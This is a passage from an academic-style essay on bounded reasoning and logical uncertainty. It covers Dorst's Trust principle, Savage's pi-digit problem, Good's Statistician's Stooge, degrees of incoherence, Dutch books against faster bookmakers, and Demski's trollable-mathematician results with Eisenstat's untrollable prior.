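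Dorst's replacement is a principle he calls Trust. Let P be the credences that her evidence now supports, and let P′ be the credences supported by evidence that is at least as informed, which may be the same evidence. Trust requires that, for all claims H and G and every number t,

P(H | G and P′(H|G) ≥ t) ≥ t

In the simplest case, where G is already certain, this means that H is at least 70% likely, supposing that better evidence makes it at least 70% likely. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has a similar form. The clock case violates Trust because, supposing that her credence in "odd" will be at least 2/3, the position is certain to be even.

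The inequality allows for Mil's uncertainty. If she learns that the right credence is at least 0.7, she can dismiss Lois's opinion and raise her credence. If she learns that it is at most 0.7, she can dismiss Hiedi's and lower her credence to about 0.57. If she learns both, she dismisses both and ends at 0.6, so the two inequalities together do not imply reflection.

Dorst also proves that Trust holds in exactly those models where a person should expect to do at least as well by basing her decision on the evidence as by picking any fixed option. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free evidence always has this value, but his proof assumes that people know what their evidence supports.

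Trust does not rule out predictable drift. Suppose a referee gives a proof a 0.5 chance of being valid. If it is valid, checking it will give her evidence that justifies certainty. If it has a flaw, the evidence will justify only 0.5, and she won't be able to tell that it doesn't justify more. Assuming that she adopts whichever credence is justified, her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This satisfies Trust. Her evidence is bound to make validity at least 50% likely, and her credence in validity is 0.5. On the supposition that it will make validity more than 50% likely, the proof is certain to be valid. The clock has the opposite combination:

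| | Credence now | Expected later credence | Expected squared error now | Expected squared error later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock: the position is odd | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Referee: the proof is valid | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The person glancing at the clock expects to become less accurate without drifting, while the referee expects to drift and become more accurate. If the referee moved her credence to 0.75 before checking, her expected squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.31.

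Some philosophers find this too convenient. Gallow, in *Updating for Externalists*, credits Bernhard Salow with showing that people who update by conditionalization, and who can be unsure what their evidence is, can design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in whatever they like. Gallow calls this deliberate self-delusion. The referee's case also depends on her being unable to tell that her evidence justifies only 0.5. If she could tell, she would conclude that the proof was flawed, since a valid one would have justified certainty, and the drift would disappear. People often can't tell how strong their own reasons are, so some of their foreseeable drift may be excusable. A reasoner that can inspect its credences and knows that they match its evidence does not have this excuse.

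### Longer thought and impaired thought

In most of the exceptions, the later self is worse placed to judge than the present one. LSQ and the sirens damage judgement, the diner loses information, and the traveller in Shangri-La can no longer rely on her memory. Bounded reasoners face similar losses in ordinary work. A mathematician who has just proved a lemma may expect that next year she will remember only that lemmas of this kind usually hold. She can foresee that her credence in the lemma will fall to, say, 0.9, but she has no reason to lower it today.

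Luc Bovens's 1995 example is closer to the case of someone who will think for longer. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens argued that she should stand by the hypothesis for now, because expecting evidence against it is not the same as having that evidence. Briggs disagrees. If the scientist expects to learn only true and unmisleading things, and to respond to them properly, then reflection applies to her, and the more likely she thinks she is to end up in doubt, the lower her credence should be now. Briggs's argument is stronger, because although the scientist does not yet have the particular facts that will change her mind, she knows the record of people in her position, which is evidence about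 her own hypothesis.

In Briggs's example, an agnostic is considering a doctoral programme where all the professors think that one may choose what to believe, and she expects that studying there would make her a theist. She should ignore this forecast if she thinks the programme would corrupt her standards, but follow it if she thinks the programme would teach her to pick up evidence that she now misses. If she expects some of each, she should follow it part of the way, with D measuring the discount. A mathematician about to learn a new method of proof will usually expect it to help her pick up evidence that she now misses.

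The person who said 60% will receive no new evidence during her hour, so Briggs's proof doesn't cover her. She can't be certain that she will update by her present conditional credences, because correcting them is part of the purpose of thinking. In these respects she is like the drug taker, but her later belief can be evidence of what is true. Briggs assumes that typically, once we know what evidence a person has, the fact that she holds a belief gives us no further information about whether it is true. This holds for the LSQ taker's belief that she can fly, but not for a conclusion about arithmetic reached by careful work, which leads to true conclusions more often than false ones. If she trusts that after an hour's thought she will, on average, judge the strength of her reasons correctly, D is zero and the formula reduces to reflection.

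Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a theorem that covers belief changes not prompted by any obvious observation. One can represent a shift from a starting credence function to a set of possible later ones as conditionalization if and only if they satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Suppose a person's credence in a claim can only end at 0.95 or 0.65. If she starts at 0.60, the shift has no such representation, because no weighted average of 0.95 and 0.65 equals 0.60. If she starts at 0.80, equal weights give the right average, and the shift can be represented as though she had observed the result of her thinking and conditionalized on it.

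## Treating the result of a computation as evidence

A bounded reasoner might take Huttegger's representation literally and treat the output of a calculation as evidence, as the householder treats the reading on his gauge. The standard theory of probability doesn't allow this, because a reasoner who follows it already knows the output of every calculation.

Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, gives the usual example. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be changed to allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it. Hacking replied the same year, pointing out that the difficulty is entirely general.

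Suppose a person wins a dollar for naming the digit correctly. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth 10 cents, while computing the digit first guarantees the dollar. Computing is therefore worth 90 cents more than guessing, and the person should guess if computing costs more than that. But this reasoning assumes a credence of 0.1 in each digit, which violates the theory. A reasoner who satisfied the theory would already be certain of the digit and would pay nothing to compute it. So under the theory, the work a real person would have to do to comply with it has no value.

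The demand comes from Bruno de Finetti's betting argument, which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) present as a game in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*. A person names a price p for a quantity X. An opponent then chooses a stake a, positive or negative, and the person receives a(X − p). Her prices are incoherent if the opponent can choose finitely many stakes so that she loses money overall in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that her prices are coherent exactly when they are all expected values under a single probability distribution.

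Let X be the sixth decimal digit of pi. Pi begins 3.141592, so X is 2 in every possible state. Someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely will name the average digit, 4.5, as her price. At a stake of $1, she receives 2 − 4.5, so she loses $2.50 in every state. Any price other than 2 exposes her to a sure loss.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane review three ways out, which they had discussed in a joint paper of 2012.

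### An assistant who hides the question

I. J. Good invented the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data but passes on only what the statistician has told him to. Withholding data like this is normally bad practice, because a person should base her credences on everything she knows. But it allows the statistician to learn a digit of pi while remaining coherent.

The Stooge draws a circle of radius √2 around the origin, with area 2π, and inside it a square with corners at (±1, ±1) and area 4. A point chosen at random from the circle lands in the square with probability 4/(2π) = 2/π. He chooses points at random and tells the statistician only whether each one landed in "region S". She knows that someone could construct S with ruler and compass, but not that it is the square. For her, the probability θ of a hit is an ordinary unknown quantity, and she starts by treating all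 values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

In the example, the Stooge draws 10¹⁶ points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them land in S. By Bayes's theorem, the statistician should be more than 99.9% sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, and every value in that range puts π between 3.141592 and 3.141593. He can therefore report that her credence that the sixth decimal of π is 2 is at least 0.999. Drawing the points at a billion a second would take him about four months.

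The statistician is a coherent reasoner facing an ordinary unknown, so her expected later credence must equal her present one. She first estimates θ at 1/2. A hit would raise her estimate to 2/3 and a miss would lower it to 1/3, and she considers the two equally likely.

However, this balance concerns θ, not the digit. On her starting assumptions, the values of θ that correspond to a pi beginning 3.141592 have a total probability of about two in ten million. But if she knows that pi begins 3.14159, her credence that the next digit is 2 should be 0.1. The Stooge could remove the mismatch by telling her at the outset that θ lies between 0.63661828 and 0.63662031, which would give each possible digit a probability of about 0.1. But he would first have to know exactly what she knows about pi and translate it into facts about θ.

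Seidenfeld and colleagues object to the method on similar grounds, because they see no clear way for the statistician to state what she knows precisely enough to construct the right substitute. The Stooge also has to know what S is to check a point, though he hides this from the statistician, and a person thinking alone would have to be both the statistician and the Stooge.

### Weaker rules for what a reasoner must recognise

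Probability theory normally assigns credences to a set of propositions that is closed under logic. If A and B have credences, then so does "A and B", and logically equivalent propositions have the same credence. Several philosophers have tried to weaken these closure conditions while keeping the rest of the theory.

In 1983, Daniel Garber held his reasoner only to the logic of "and", "or" and "not". She treats "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" as a single unit, ignoring its arithmetical content, so she may give it a probability of 0.1. In 2004, Haim Gaifman restricted the rules of entailment so that equivalent sentences can receive different credences. Hacking, as Seidenfeld and colleagues read him, let the agent decide which possibilities to recognise. De Finetti required coherent prices only for quantities that can be built by adding and scaling those already priced, so a person who has prices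 for A and for B doesn't need one for "A and B".

Conservation of expected evidence still holds under most of this weakening. The proof only needs to divide H into "H and E" and "H and not E", which Garber's rules allow for any sentences his reasoner can state. If the reasoner updates by her conditional credences, her expected later credence in H must equal her present one. For Gaifman and Hacking, the same holds whenever the reasoner has recognised these propositions and how they are related.

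De Finetti's version has a gap, because a person may have no credence in "H and E". In Corfield's example, a man is 50% sure of a formula for a truncated cone and 60% sure that it will pass a check. If he hasn't noticed that a correct formula must pass, coherence allows him any credence from 0.1 to 0.5 in "the formula is correct and passes", so his credence in the formula after a pass could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. Whichever value he chooses, his credence after a failure would be the one that makes his expected later credence 0.5. Until he chooses, he has no expected later credence to compare with his present one.

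According to Seidenfeld and colleagues, the weakened rules are still too strict to describe ordinary uncertainty about mathematics. Garber's reasoner, for example, must be certain of every sentence that is true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone. One can write the multiplication of two binary numbers in those terms. The claim that no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 1,000,000,000,039 then becomes a sentence with thousands of connectives that is true whatever digits the two numbers have. Garber's reasoner must therefore be certain of it, although a person may find it as hard to check as the original divisions.

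Hacking's proposal avoids this problem, but Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how coherent prices would still differ from incoherent ones if agents can choose their own possibilities. They also object that none of the four proposals includes a theory of decision, so a person who adopted one would still not know whether to pay for the digit.

### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues favour a third response, which is to accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. Rounding coherent probabilities to either two or ten decimal places can expose a person to a sure loss, but the two are hardly equally bad.

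Doubling every stake doubles a sure loss without making anyone's opinions worse, so the rate of loss is the loss divided by a measure of the size of the bets. Suppose someone will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for tickets on three events, exactly one of which will happen. Each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. If she buys all three, she spends $1.50 and gets back $1, so she loses 50 cents of the $1.50 she put at risk, a rate of one third.

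For a single mathematical claim, they divide the loss by the stake alone, so the degree of incoherence is the distance between the person's credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A credence of 0.036 that 1,000,000,000,039 is prime has an incoherence of 0.964. The quick checks on the number's digits raise the credence to 0.14 and so lower the incoherence to 0.86.

A reasoner can't calculate how far her credence is from the truth for a claim she has not settled, and trying to minimise the expected distance would lead her to misstate her credence. Suppose her credence that a digit is 2 is 0.1. If she states 0.1, the expected distance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she states 0, it is only 0.10, so she would do better by pretending to be certain that the digit is not 2. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, judges mathematical credences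 by strictly proper scoring rules, under which a person gets the best expected score only by stating her real credence. Squared distance is one such rule, with an expected penalty of 0.09 for stating 0.1 and 0.10 for stating 0.

Seidenfeld and colleagues instead use their measure to find ways of reasoning that do not make an incoherent person worse off. Suppose someone's credences in three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. She now has to price a bet on the third outcome against the first, and the bet is void if the second occurs. If she uses the usual ratio, 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, her guaranteed rate of loss does not increase.

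They also prove a result about someone who starts with incoherent credences about an unknown quantity and applies Bayes's rule to a long series of independent random draws. If she has coherent probabilities for the draws given each value of the quantity, and has ruled no value out, her incoherence almost surely shrinks to zero and her credences concentrate on the true value. She can therefore estimate 2/π from random points without a Stooge, even if she knows that S is the inscribed square.

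This result does not require her expected later credence to equal her present one. Suppose she again starts with an estimate of 1/2, which a hit would raise to 2/3 and a miss would lower to 1/3. About 64% of points land in the square, so over many repetitions her average estimate after one point would be 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/3, or about 0.55. With more points it would approach the true value, about 0.64. If she knows that pi is about 3.14, she could have predicted this rise with one division.

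### Credences that depend on the computing done so far

Good also proposed letting probabilities change through calculation alone. In papers of 1968 and 1977, he called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". The later paper applied the idea to computer chess. Every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play, but a program that has searched a few moves ahead can usefully give White a 70% chance of winning and revise that figure after searching further.

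A probability can be called dynamic and still drift predictably, because the term doesn't specify how the probability should change. For example, if a chess program stops searching just after White has taken a piece, White's chances look better than they will one move later, when Black takes a piece back. Programmers can foresee this drift, and they remove it with a little extra computation by making the program follow such exchanges to the end before it evaluates the position.

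MacFie also makes credence depend on the available computation, but asks which credences would perform best. MacFie looks for the rule that, for a given amount of computation, assigns credences with the best average score over the claims likely to come up. This question makes sense only for a class of claims, because the best output for a single claim is its truth value.

If the score is squared distance, an optimal rule cannot have any average drift. Suppose a rule's credences are on average 0.05 lower than the share of claims that are true. Adding 0.05 to each credence, with a ceiling of 1, would reduce the average squared error by at least 0.0025 and take almost no extra computation, so the original rule was not optimal. An optimal rule's average credence must therefore equal the share of true claims at every budget, so it can't change as the budget grows.

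The argument also applies within any sizeable group of claims that can be picked out by a test needing little computation, because one could make the correction in that group alone. The second part of the norm, which concerns many claims, follows from this. The argument implies nothing about a single claim, and it assumes somebody has found the best rule.

### When the proof of conservation carries over

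The first part of the norm, on single claims, needs much less coherence than the standard theory demands. Suppose a program will print one of the outputs 1 to n, and let Oₖ be the proposition that it prints k. Three conditions are enough:

1. The reasoner treats each Oₖ as an ordinary proposition with a credence above zero, and has a credence in "H and Oₖ" for each k.
2. Her credences are additive, so those in the outputs sum to 1 and those in "H and Oₖ" sum to P(H).
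3. After seeing output k, she adopts her old conditional credence P(H|Oₖ).

The second condition implies that P(H) is the sum of P(Oₖ) × P(H|Oₖ) over the outputs, just as the original proof summed over E and not-E. By the third condition, this sum is her expected later credence.

The proof holds even if only one of the outputs is logically possible. Suppose H is the claim that the sixth decimal of pi is even, and a program will report only whether that digit is below 5. Someone who assigns each digit a probability of 0.1 thinks the two reports are equally likely. "Below 5" would raise her credence in H from 0.5 to 0.6, because three of the five remaining digits (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4) are even. "5 or above" would lower it to 0.4. The average is 0.5, which equals her current credence, even though the second report is impossible because the digit is 2.

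She still breaks the laws of probability by being unsure of the digit, but the proof requires only that she be coherent about H and the outputs of one program, which she can often manage. Under the same conditions, she can also work out that computing the digit is worth 90 cents to her, so she can answer Savage, at least for a single bet.

Hacking named the third condition the dynamic assumption. Seidenfeld and colleagues warn against confusing it with coherence, which fixes only the price of a bet that is called off unless Oₖ is true.

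### How the conditions fail

People's credences are often inconsistent. Someone might give H a credence of 0.30 and think a program equally likely to print "yes" or "no". If she also expects to have a credence of 0.8 in H after "yes" and 0.1 after "no", her expected later credence is 0.45. She can find this conflict in seconds, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which number is wrong. She could raise her present credence to 0.45, keep it at 0.30 and lower her probability for "yes" to about 0.29, or revise one of the conditional credences. With a larger program, she may not be able to find the conflict at all. A program that prints a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible outputs, too many for anyone to check the sum term by term.

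The conditional credences may also need computing. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a statistician who knows that S is the inscribed square, and that her credence in a random point landing there should therefore be 2/π. But she knows only the first five decimals of pi. Long division gives her 0.6366 followed by either a 1 or a 2, which isn't precise enough for her to tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a $1 ticket on S.

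Her credence in H given each output of a program may be just as hard to work out. If there are 1,000 possible outputs and each conditional credence takes a minute to calculate, she would need almost 17 hours to calculate them all in advance, but only one minute if she waits for the output. Waiting is sensible, and unless she has a shortcut to the average, the norm for single claims then requires nothing of her. She could instead estimate what the 1,000 calculations would give, but those estimates would themselves be credences about mathematics that further computing might change. MacFie avoids this regress by assuming that whoever assesses a rule can always do the analysis required.

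Finally, the program might do something she had not listed, such as crash. She could reserve some credence for "anything else", and her credences would still add up to 1. But she can't work out how an output she is unable to describe should affect her credence in H.

New concepts are a bigger problem for conservation than unexpected outputs are. In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in a well-known series from number theory, is one more than 196,883, a number that arises in the study of a huge group of symmetries called the Monster. Mathematicians soon suspected a deep connection between the two subjects, and Richard Borcherds later proved one. Someone who had calculated the coefficient ten years earlier would probably have had no credence in such a connection, not even zero. Conservation requires her present credence to equal her expected later credence,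 so it can't apply if she has no present credence.

### The bookmaker with a faster computer

A bookmaker who has computed the sixth decimal of pi can take money from a reasoner who gives each digit probability 0.1. He buys a $1 ticket on the digit 2 from her for 10 cents and collects the dollar. She can reduce her loss by setting separate prices for buying and selling, as in the theory of lower and upper probabilities that C. A. B. Smith developed in 1961. If she buys at 5 cents and sells at 15, the bookmaker makes 85 cents instead of 90. To be safe whatever the digit is, she would have to pay nothing for any ticket and sell none for less than a dollar, which amounts to never betting on arithmetic.

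Nobody thinks a bettor irrational for losing to someone who has already seen the end of the race. The usual Dutch book argument excludes such a bookmaker by allowing him no information that the bettor lacks. When the bettor is a bounded reasoner, the argument must also limit what he can compute:

| What the bookmaker relies on | Her prices for $1 tickets | Her sure loss | Could she have found the bets? |
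|---|---|---|---|
| Her prices alone | 30 cents on each of two incompatible claims, 70 cents on "one or the other" | 10 cents | Yes, by adding two numbers |
| Her price and her own forecast | 50 cents today, 70 cents tomorrow | 20 cents | Yes, from the forecast she has made |
| A long calculation | 10 cents on each digit | 90 cents | No |

The largest loss in the table is the only one that doesn't indicate a fault in her reasoning, so the size of a sure loss is a poor guide to irrationality.

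Giving the bookmaker an equally fast computer does not make the contest fair, because she must quote prices for every digit while the bettor can choose which ones to bet on. Suppose there are 1,000 remote digits, each of which takes an hour to compute, and both sides have ten hours. She can compute ten digits, but she must price the other 990 at 10 cents per ticket. He computes ten of his own choice and bets only on those. On average, she will have computed only a tenth of a digit from his ten, so he makes about $8.90.

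MacFie describes a similar problem in a market where a seller quotes a price for every asset in a large class and a buyer then chooses how much of each to buy. Each asset's payoff is already fixed but may be hard to compute. MacFie considers it unclear, given current knowledge of computational complexity, whether the seller can avoid giving the buyer a risk-free profit, known as arbitrage.

Suppose the payoffs depend on whether formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" have any assignment of truth values that makes them true, and the seller and the buyer must both use polynomial-time programs. Unless P equals NP, the buyer can still gain more than some fixed amount infinitely often as the formulas get longer. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, which would mean that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The buyer's program may run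 for longer than the seller's, because "polynomial time" sets no single maximum running time.

A fair test has to limit what the bookmaker can do on each claim. If the reasoner has ten seconds to set odds on a digit, he should choose his bets only by a procedure that she could have run on that digit in those ten seconds. This stops him from computing remote digits, but he can still profit if, say, she gives large numbers ending in 5 some chance of being prime. He must also win over a long series of claims, because he could win a single bet by luck. Garrabrant and colleagues impose a related restriction, requiring their reasoner to withstand only efficient traders and letting it compute for far longer than any one of them.

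## When the order of proofs can steer belief

If a reasoner treats the results of computations as evidence, the order in which she receives any finite set of results doesn't affect her final credences, because conditioning on A and then B gives the same credences as conditioning on B and then A. But there are infinitely many theorems, so she never sees them all, and her credence in an open question depends on which ones she has seen so far. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who picks the theorems can move that credence to almost any value without telling her anything false.

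Demski calls this person a troll. A reasoner is trollable about a sentence x if, whatever theorems she has already seen, a troll can bring her credence in x as close to 0 or 1 as he likes by showing her finitely many more. He can move it back and forth as often as he likes, until somebody proves or refutes x.

### Thirty true statements about pi

Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.5 in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. She hasn't worked out the digits of pi beyond the first few. She gives each later digit an even chance of being even, and treats the digits as independent of each other and of the conjecture. The troll computes one of these digits, finds that it is even, and gives her this theorem:

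*If the twin prime conjecture is true, then this digit is even.*

The theorem holds because the digit is even. But she had given a probability of 0.25 to each of four cases (conjecture true or false, digit even or odd), and the theorem rules out the case where the conjecture is true and the digit is odd. Her credence in the conjecture therefore falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. If the troll had told her outright that the digit was even, her credence would have stayed at 0.5.

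He can repeat this with new digits, always stating their parity truthfully. To raise her credence, he begins his theorems with "if the conjecture is false" instead.

| Theorems she has seen | Odds on the conjecture | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 beginning "if it is true" | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 beginning "if it is true" | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 10 beginning "if it is true" | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 |
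| Those 10, then 20 beginning "if it is false" | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 |

A human reader of the proofs would notice that they never use the conjecture. Demski's mathematician conditions only on the statement proved, as a program might if it stored its theorems and discarded the proofs. Still, people respond similarly to surprising consequences. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem, proved using the axiom of choice, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning of the theorem may make someone doubt the axiom.

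### Why a suitable theorem always exists

The mathematician could defeat this particular troll by computing thirty digits of pi. A proof that Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant shows that no amount of preparation would defeat every troll. It assumes four things about her:

- A program can calculate her credence in any sentence of arithmetic.
- Her credences obey the laws of probability as far as the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is concerned.
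- She gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, a credence of 0.
- When she sees a theorem, she conditions on it.

The second assumption doesn't require her to respect every consequence of the axioms, which the first assumption would make impossible. The troll starts with any x to which she gives a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and proceeds as follows.

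1. He looks for a theorem t with P(t|x) ≤ 1/2. One must exist. If she gave every theorem more than 1/2 on the supposition that x is true, she would give every refutable sentence less than 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by checking her credences. But logicians have proved that no program can halt on every sentence, answering "yes" to all the theorems and "no" to all the refutable ones.
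2. He shows her "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is.
3. This rules out the cases where x is true and t false. What remains of her credence in x is P(x and t), at most half of P(x), while P(not x) loses nothing. Once she rescales the two to add up to 1, the odds on x have at least halved.
4. Her new credences still satisfy the assumptions, so he goes back to the first step.

To raise her credence, he does the same with "not x" in place of x.

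Demski's main theorem concerns a mathematician who conditions on "t is provable" rather than on t, and who believes that whatever is provable is true. Demski had hoped that such a reasoner would update on new proofs in a way her earlier self would endorse. The troll now targets the claim that x is irrefutable, which she thinks follows from x. He finds a theorem y such that, supposing x is irrefutable, she gives at most 1/2 to y being irrefutable. He then shows her that "if x, then y" is provable. If x is irrefutable, y must be too, because a refutation of y would give a refutation of x, so the proof eliminates at least half of the probability she gave to x being irrefutable. If x is refutable, "if x, then y" is provable for any y, so the proof eliminates none of the probability she gave to x being refutable. The odds that x is irrefutable therefore at least halve, as before, which lowers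 her credence in x too.

Nor does the troll have to be clever. In a follow-up from May 2016, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski considers one who simply goes through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, showing that x implies each in turn. In the simpler setting, where she conditions on the theorems themselves, n such reports multiply the odds on x by

P(y₁ and y₂ and … and yₙ | x)

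This number must shrink towards 0 as n grows. If it levelled off above 0, one could use her credences to generate, with positive probability, a complete and consistent theory containing every theorem of arithmetic, and no computable process can do that, even with random numbers. So a single list of theorems works against every reasoner who meets the assumptions, including one with far more computing power than the troll.

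### True, or shown to be true

This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. Before the proof of the first theorem about pi, the mathematician gave the theorem a credence of 0.75. Had it turned out false, the conjecture would have been true and the digit odd, so her credence in the conjecture would have risen to 1. Her expected credence in the conjecture was therefore 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, the same as before the proof.

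Large swings are also rare by her own probabilities. For any martingale that cannot go below zero, the chance of ever climbing from p to r is at most p/r. At a credence of 0.001, she would have given it at most about one chance in a thousand of ever reaching 0.999, but the troll always gets it there.

He can do so because he would never have reported that the first theorem was false. If the digit had been odd, he would have shown her "if the conjecture is true, then this digit is odd", and her credence would still have fallen to 1/3. So someone who knows how he chooses his theorems, but conditions only on their content, can foresee their credence falling from 1/2 to 1/3. The proof of conservation assumed that she would learn which of two incompatible claims was true, but the troll's two possible reports are compatible, since both are true if the conjecture is false.

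She should condition on the fact that he showed her the "even" theorem. He does that whenever the digit is even, which has probability 1/2 whether the conjecture is true or false. So she learns about the digit but nothing about the conjecture, and her credence in it should stay at 0.5.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the same distinction with a salesman who may say only true things about a box but can choose which. The salesman mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes that contain a diamond. The buyer should ask how likely the salesman would be to mention the stamp if the box were empty, rather than how likely an empty box is to have one. Demski reports a similar suggestion from a discussion of the trolling result, that the mathematician should model how the troll chooses proofs, but had found no good way to build this into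 a prior.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found one way, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It starts from a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence of arithmetic some chance of being drawn. The reasoner imagines that somebody builds an endless list by this procedure:

1. Draw a sentence at random from μ.
2. If it contradicts the sentences already on the list, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone, throw it away and draw again. Otherwise add it to the list.
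3. Go back to the first step.

Her credence in a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list. Demski had used a similar list earlier. Eisenstat proposed treating it as the order in which proofs arrive, so that when T is the fifth theorem the reasoner sees, she conditions on "the fifth sentence on the list is T" rather than on T.

Suppose the sentences so far don't settle x. The next draw is x with probability μ(x), and throwing out contradictory draws can only raise that probability. Her credence in x is therefore at least μ(x). The same argument for "not x" shows that it is at most 1 − μ(not x). No sequence of theorems can move her credence outside those limits without settling x.

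This weakens the pi trick. Suppose μ gives 0.01 each to the twin prime conjecture and its negation, and 0.001 each to "even" and "odd" for ten digits, and that sentences linking them are rare enough to ignore. After ten theorems of the form "if the conjecture is true, then this digit is even", the conjecture is left off the list if its negation, or "odd" for any of the ten digits, comes up before it. Those eleven sentences have a total weight of 0.02 and the conjecture has 0.01, so her credence falls from 0.5 to about 1/3, compared with 0.001 under the earlier prior. More digits would add more such sentences, but their total weight can't exceed 1, so her credence never drops below 0.01.

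Her credences also settle down as theorems accumulate, even for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. The martingale convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this, since the trolled mathematician's credences were also a martingale and swung forever. By the convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as hers does, converges with probability 1. But that probability is her own, and she is certain that the list will eventually settle every sentence. A list containing only the theorems of arithmetic never does, so she gives it probability 0, and the convergence theorem implies nothing about that case.

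Demski can therefore prove convergence directly. For any sentence x, there is a finite set of sentences, including x and its negation, large enough that the imagined draws will almost certainly hit one of those two before leaving the set. Only finitely many logical relations hold among the sentences in the set, so after some point no new theorem will reveal another. From then on, a theorem linking x to a sentence outside the set barely changes x's probability, because the draws will almost certainly settle x first. The limit depends only on which theorems are eventually proved, not on their order.

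### What the construction gives up

The limits protect few sentences in practice. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a floor of 0.01 or more. If μ gives a conjecture and its negation a billionth each, her credence in the conjecture can still swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The limits also apply when nobody has selected the evidence to steer her, so she can never become surer of an unproved conjecture than its limits allow, however strong the evidence for it.

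She also can't learn from the pattern of the proofs she sees. After a thousand theorems about pi, she still expects the next sentence to come from μ, subject only to consistency. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) shows why this matters with a program that has printed many sentences. If all those checked so far are true, a sensible reasoner comes to trust the rest. The essay sketches a richer prior that would draw random programs as candidate rules for which sentences may come next, and drop the ones that fail. But some of these rules eventually forbid both a sentence and its negation, and the essay leaves that problem open.

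Finally, Eisenstat's reasoner has to check every draw for consistency in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Like Garber's reasoner, she is never uncertain about a sentence that this logic can prove or disprove, however long the sentence is.

### The cost of modelling the selection

Eisenstat's prior contains one fixed assumption about how theorems arrive. A more ambitious reasoner would consider many ways the theorems might be chosen and learn which one is in use. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) uses the trolling results to explain why this causes trouble for a Bayesian. The trouble arises even when the speaker is very simple.

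Suppose a listener is certain that a speaker says only true things, and gives positive credence to a hypothesis S, on which he will recite the theorems of arithmetic in a definite order. Under S, she can predict each sentence by running a short program. Since she is certain that he is honest, she must give credence 1, supposing S, to everything he will say, and credence 0 to its negation. Her credences given S would then separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

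So she can't have computable credences, be certain of the speaker's honesty and take S seriously all at once. His next sentence is easy to predict, but a coherent listener must also believe already, on the supposition of S, what he will say in a million years. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids this conflict because she gives probability 0 to any single infinite list, including a recital of the theorems in order.

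*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) describes a more everyday difficulty. Two political camps each have sources of unknown reliability, and a reader persuaded by either camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. She would have to work out the facts and how the sources filter them at the same time, using each to infer the other.

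### A reasoner's own search

Demski's main worry was always a bad order of proofs in the reasoner's own theorem prover, which is what the troll stands for in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*. A program that tests a conjecture x by deriving its consequences will prove theorems of the form "if x, then t". If it conditions on each of them and never derives anything from "not x", its credence in x may fall for no good reason. A reader of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested following each such theorem with "if not x, then t". In the pi example, this would take the mathematician's credence from 1/2 to 1/3 and then back to 1/2, because the two theorems together show only that the digit is even.

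People more often look for a proof of what they hope is true than for a counterexample. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.5 in a conjecture and ten hours to spend on it. If the conjecture is true, each hour she spends looking for a proof adds five percentage points to her chance of finding one. If it is false, each hour she spends looking for a counterexample adds five points to her chance of finding one. She will treat a proof or a counterexample as conclusive, but she may forget to treat a failed search as evidence.

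| Hours on proof / counterexample | Chance of finding a proof | Chance of finding a counterexample | Correct credence if she finds neither | Expected later credence if she ignores the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

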